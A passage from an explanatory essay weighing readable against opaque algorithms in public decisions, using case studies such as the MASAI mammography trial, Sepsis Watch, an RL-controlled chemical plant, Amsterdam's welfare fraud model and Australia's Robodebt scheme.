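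The gap between the caseworkers and the algorithms is also less impressive than it looks, because limited budgets left about three quarters of the jobseekers without a programme, while all the computed policies put everyone on one. If a government could pay for places for only a quarter of the jobseekers, the choice of who got them would matter much more, and the black box's advantage might grow.

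The fairness adjustment can make even this short tree unreadable. A tree that leaves out sex and nationality can still treat the groups unequally, because earnings and qualifications differ between them. The researchers therefore replace each person's earnings with their rank among people of the same sex and nationality status. A question in the tree might then be whether someone's earnings rank is at most 0.33. The tree is as short as before, but a caseworker whose file lists earnings in francs can't use it, and a legislator can't judge whether the threshold is reasonable.

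To solve this, the researchers convert each threshold back into francs or years separately for Swiss men, Swiss women, foreign men and foreign women, so the readable version has different thresholds for each group. Two people with the same age, earnings and qualifications may be sent on different courses because one is a foreign woman and the other a Swiss man. Some legislators would defend this as equal access and others would call it discrimination, a debate they could hardly have had if they had seen only a table of ranks.

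Even the readable version assigns some people at random. When many people have exactly the threshold value, the tree randomly sends a fixed share of them down each branch. A jobseeker who looked up the rule might learn only that they had an 80 percent chance of being assigned to a particular course.

### Experiments on government decisions

Officials apply a legislature's rules to individual cases, often with advice from software. *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) compared readable and opaque advice on asylum and residence permit applications that resembled real Dutch cases. Participants received the relevant law and decided 30 cases with no advice, with advice from written rules they could inspect, or with advice from an opaque machine learning model that also gave its level of certainty. The researchers made half of the advice wrong.

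Participants got an average of 23.20 cases right with no advice, 24.65 with the opaque model and 25.80 with the readable rules. The advantage of the rules over the model is about 0.4 standard deviations, much more than the 0.09 that explanations added in Haag's pooled experiments.

Anyone who always followed the advice would have got only 15 cases right. To average 25.80 correct, participants with the readable rules must have overruled at least 10.8 of the 15 wrong suggestions, though few people caught them all.

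Readability may not fully explain the result. The rules and the model gave the same number of wrong suggestions, but for different reasons. The rules often failed because a case involved an exception that nobody had written down, and someone with the law at hand might spot such an exception more easily than a mistake the model had learned from bad data. The rules also restated the law that participants were trying to apply, so participants may have used them as a checklist.

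Most participants were master's students in programmes that prepare people for government work, and only a few were civil servants. The researchers counted international students as experienced because they had applied for visas themselves. Participants counted as experienced did better in every condition, but applying for a visa differs from deciding thousands of applications.

People can also follow advice selectively. In experiments on predictions of teachers' performance, participants didn't follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert, but they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants did not show this pattern. If it does occur elsewhere, readable reasons might not prevent it, because people who already expect a teacher to do badly may not look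 closely at the reasons for a low score.

Another reason for governments to explain decisions is that citizens have to live with them. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* reports that transparency about an algorithm affects how trustworthy people think automated decisions are. That matters to a lawmaker who wants people to accept a new system, whether or not its decisions are right.

### From officials to legislators

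Researchers do not seem to have run an experiment in which elected legislators judge a machine-designed rule with and without an explanation. Studies of officials are only a partial substitute. An official who decides a permit application applies existing law, so researchers can mark the answer right or wrong. Legislators decide what the law should be, and they may disagree about a tax schedule even if they all understand it perfectly.

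The finding that applies best to lawmaking is that people miss some mistakes even when they can read the rules. Legislators could miss the two-year loophole in a readable tax table, just as the participants missed some of the bad advice. Researchers could test this by giving legislative staff a tax table with a known loophole, with or without the results of the simulation that produced the table, and counting how many find the loophole.

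Such a test would still understate what a parliament can do. The participants in these experiments worked alone and spent a minute or two on each case. A bill goes through committees over weeks or months, and its opponents have a strong incentive to look for faults. If one of them finds the loophole, everyone else can check it with the same table. With an opaque planner, they could test only the cases they thought of, and only if the government gave them access.

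## What happened with opaque and readable systems in real use

Well-documented cases show that people can use an algorithm well without understanding it, and that a readable system can still do great harm. A breast screening programme in Sweden found more cancers with the help of a neural network that nobody can follow. The Australian government unlawfully claimed A$1.763 billion from benefit recipients using a rule that amounts to dividing one number by another.

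A few cases can refute a universal claim, but they are weak evidence about what usually happens. People write about systems that succeeded or caused a scandal, and seldom about the ones a hospital switched off. The opaque systems described here also ran in places where staff could check the results, while two of the readable ones decided which benefit claimants to pursue. That difference may matter more than readability. Nobody ran any of these systems with explanations for some users and without them for others, so we have to infer the role of understanding from what people could see and what stopped the mistakes.

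### One reader instead of two

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. In the MASAI trial, Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and their colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). The AI was Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as a convolutional neural network, a type of network used for images.

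Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Lund University explains that the program also marked suspicious findings on the images. Radiologists therefore saw a score and some marks, but no reasons for either. The rule for assigning readers is easy for anyone to follow, but it depends on a score whose calculation nobody can follow.

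| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. Sensitivity can be calculated from the first two rows. With AI, screening found 6.4 of every 7.95 cancers.

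The main worry was that more cancers would be missed if most women had only one reader. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20 percent higher than the standard one. The rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial therefore narrowly met this limit, but it did not show whether AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the trial found a 12 percent reduction, which is too strong a claim for a difference of about 11 women.

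A radiologist still looked at every mammogram and could dismiss false marks. But when a woman had a low score, nobody at the clinic could tell whether skipping the second reader was right for her. The safeguard in those cases was the trial itself, which supports the argument that doctors may use a tool that works for unknown reasons. The gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities, so it wasn't limited to the patients who were easiest to screen. The trial can't show how much the marks contributed, because every woman in the AI group had both the marks and the new way of assigning readers.

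Trial evidence also applies to a particular version of a model. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. On past screening records, version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 percent for version 1.7. The update appears to be an improvement, but it also changes which women get a second reader. A hospital could compare two versions of a readable model line by line, but to compare versions of Transpara, someone has to run both on old images and tally the results.

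### A nurse between the model and the doctor

Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, warns staff when a patient in the emergency department may be developing sepsis. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it indicates whether a patient is at risk but not why. A rapid response nurse receives the warning and passes it to the patient's physician, who decides whether to start treatment.

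Wired's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* (2020) reports that at first doctors sometimes responded to the nurses' calls with indifference or suspicion. Duke responded by testing the model, training staff and making the alerts part of the nurses' job. The model's developers argue in *The Human Body is a Black Box* that interpretability is a limited way to achieve transparency and accountability, and one of several.

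A physician who asks a nurse "why this patient?" may still get a useful answer, because a nurse who has looked at the record can mention the fast breathing or the rising temperature. These are the nurse's reasons for concern, not the network's reasons for the alert, but the physician can check them at the bedside. That check seems to be the main safeguard, though it would help much less with a recommended dose.

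The evidence from Duke is better on how staff came to use the system than on whether patients did better. According to the trial registration, *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, the hospital introduced the system in stages, which makes its effect hard to separate from other changes over the same months. Duke Health says that once a physician decides to treat, the software also starts timers for the tests and treatments due within three and six hours, and nurses follow up on them. Even if deaths fell, the timers might account for much of the drop, and a hospital could use timers without a neural network.

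### Valve settings that no operator had thought of

The closest real case to the policies that researchers want to make readable is in a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. A policy trained by reinforcement learning controls two valves on a distillation column there without human approval. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Yokogawa, which sells industrial control systems, developed the policy with a Japanese university, and ENEOS Materials now owns the plant. Almost everything published about the policy comes from these companies, including Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored.

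Operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The companies replaced them step by step:

1. The algorithm learned on a simulator of the plant. Its co-inventor Hiroaki Kanokogi says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that it needs only about 30 learning trials.
2. Engineers checked the policy against past and live data. They looked at what it did when problems occurred and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions, according to Yokogawa (2022).
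3. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, they sent it back for more training.
4. For six months, operators reviewed its recommended settings and typed in the ones they accepted.
5. The policy took direct control in January 2022.

Understanding the policy mattered at this plant mostly to the engineers, and before the policy controlled anything. They wanted to know whether its behaviour made sense, and people can judge that by watching what a policy does in many situations, even if they can't follow the calculation.

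The operators understood it less well. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the first 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was using the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. ENEOS reports that nobody took over manually in that time. Staff now say they learn from watching the policy, partly because a person can't work both valves at once. If the operators had overruled every move they couldn't explain, they would have lost whatever the policy had discovered, though they would also have been protected if the strange moves had been mistakes.

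The plant had other protection against mistakes. Fixed rules limited the settings the policy could choose, and the plant kept its existing alarms and interlocks, which block an action unless conditions are safe. Operators watched from the control room and could return to ordinary control at any time. People can understand all of these safeguards without understanding the policy, and an interlock works whatever the reason for a bad command. But interlocks only prevent accidents, and a policy could waste steam for months without triggering them, so somebody also has to watch the results.

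The companies report good results. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the system used 40 percent less steam than manual control, counting only the steam used to maintain the liquid level. According to Control Global's article, the system has run for more than four years without model-related problems.

Some of the companies' other statements warrant more caution. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says the same control model stayed in use after a maintenance shutdown, but its later account says a new version took over after the shutdown in spring 2022. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023), a Yokogawa vice president says the company checked the model against Japanese government guidelines. A manager from Yokogawa and one from the plant's owner had sat on the committee that wrote those guidelines. Yokogawa's 2022 announcement lists "explainable operation" as a benefit but doesn't describe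 any explanation the operators received.

### Reading a model before any patient depends on it

The pneumonia project, with its mistake about asthma, is still the best case for readable models. The researchers had trained a neural network and, on the same kind of records, a system that learned written rules. They discovered the problem by reading those rules, one of which linked asthma to a lower risk. They assumed that the network had learned the same pattern and judged it too risky for real patients. Instead, they used logistic regression, a simpler but less accurate model based on a weighted sum.

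But the system had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, as Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, explains in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Years later, a newer readable model showed that both also appeared to lower the risk. Caruana believes the network had learned this too. If the team had corrected only the asthma problem and then used the network, patients with heart disease might have been sent home.

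The later model was a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart disease) + …

Each f can be drawn as a chart, so a doctor can look at the whole model one fact at a time. Caruana says such models appear to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems, and people can correct them by hand. But to correct the asthma chart, a doctor has to judge how asthma patients would have done without intensive care, which the records don't show.

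The safeguard here was someone who knew the subject and read the whole model, not an explanation of one patient's score.

### A readable model for suspecting people

Amsterdam used a model from the same family to decide which applications for welfare benefits to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, based on the city's code, documents and test results, confirms that it was an Explainable Boosting Machine, a modern kind of additive model. It used 15 facts about each applicant's income, assets, housing and other circumstances, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Investigators could then ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

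The city first tested the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. The city adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data, and most of this gap disappeared. In a pilot on live applications in the summer of 2023, the model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. The number of investigations went up, and they were barely more likely to find a problem than under the old process. The city gave up the project in November. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, in its account of the same investigation, also says that the system had proved neither fair nor effective.

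The readable model didn't prevent this because its charts show how an applicant's housing situation changes the score, but not how often the model will wrongly flag women. That also depends on who applies and whose application turns out to be correct. The city could find out only by counting the wrong flags, which it could also have done with a black box.

The threshold shows the same problem. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, but the old process had flagged only about 7 percent of applicants. As a rough calculation, suppose the true shares were 50 and 7 percent and the scores were accurate probabilities for the training cases. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27 to 1. Among ordinary applicants these fall to

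1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096 to 1

which is a probability of about 9 percent. Someone could read the number 0.56 in the model and have no idea that it would flag so many innocent people. Lighthouse Reports also suspects that the threshold was too low, and notes that raising it would have been easy. The new biases were harder to explain.

Readability didn't settle what counts as fair, either. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of all Dutch ones, so it seems biased against non-Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6 percent of the Dutch and 33.3 percent of the others, so it also seems biased against the Dutch. Choosing between these measures is a political decision that can't be read off the charts. The city chose to equalise the first pair of figures because it wanted to spread the burden of needless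 investigations evenly.

In the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the model is described as making clear which data led to each label. Staff had training against relying on it too much, and one of them checked every flag before a full investigation. Whether the reasons helped them isn't known. What protected later applicants was a limited pilot, a count of the results, and a city government willing to stop. (The register now lists the model as out of use, but still says that it judges applications better than staff do.)

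### A rule that its own lawyers had questioned

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a much simpler rule. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why or repay the supposed debt.

Suppose someone earns A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Their yearly earnings of A$16,900 average A$650 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the rule finds an overpayment of A$250 a fortnight, or A$3,250 over 13 fortnights, although the person owes nothing. (The amounts and the benefit formula are invented.) Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the scheme,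 points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that earnings are often uneven, particularly for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

Anyone who knows how casual work is paid can easily find this flaw, and officials did find it. In the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) quotes the official inquiry's finding that government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Separate policy advice said that debts calculated this way might be wrong. The rule was easy to understand, but ministers approved it without being shown it. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change.

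The government continued the scheme even after tribunals had repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. It unlawfully claimed money from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Beach writes that many documented deaths were connected to these claims. The scheme ended in November 2019, the same month the victims' class action began. In June 2026 the court approved up to A$475 million in further compensation.

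Robodebt also removed a safeguard. In earlier years, a staff member reviewed the file when it didn't match the tax records, and could have noticed that someone had worked for only half the year. The automated system made the same error in every such case. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the inquiry as saying the system was "extremely rigid" until people changed its rules.

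Supporters of interpretable policies could reply that Robodebt was never readable for the people it affected. By Rudin's definition, a simple rule is still a black box to them if the government doesn't publish it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) seems to agree in part. It recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to have them reviewed, and let independent experts examine the rules. But the government's own lawyers had warned about the scheme without needing a plainer explanation, and their warning changed nothing. To address this, the commission recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a change in the law go to Cabinet with the proposal.
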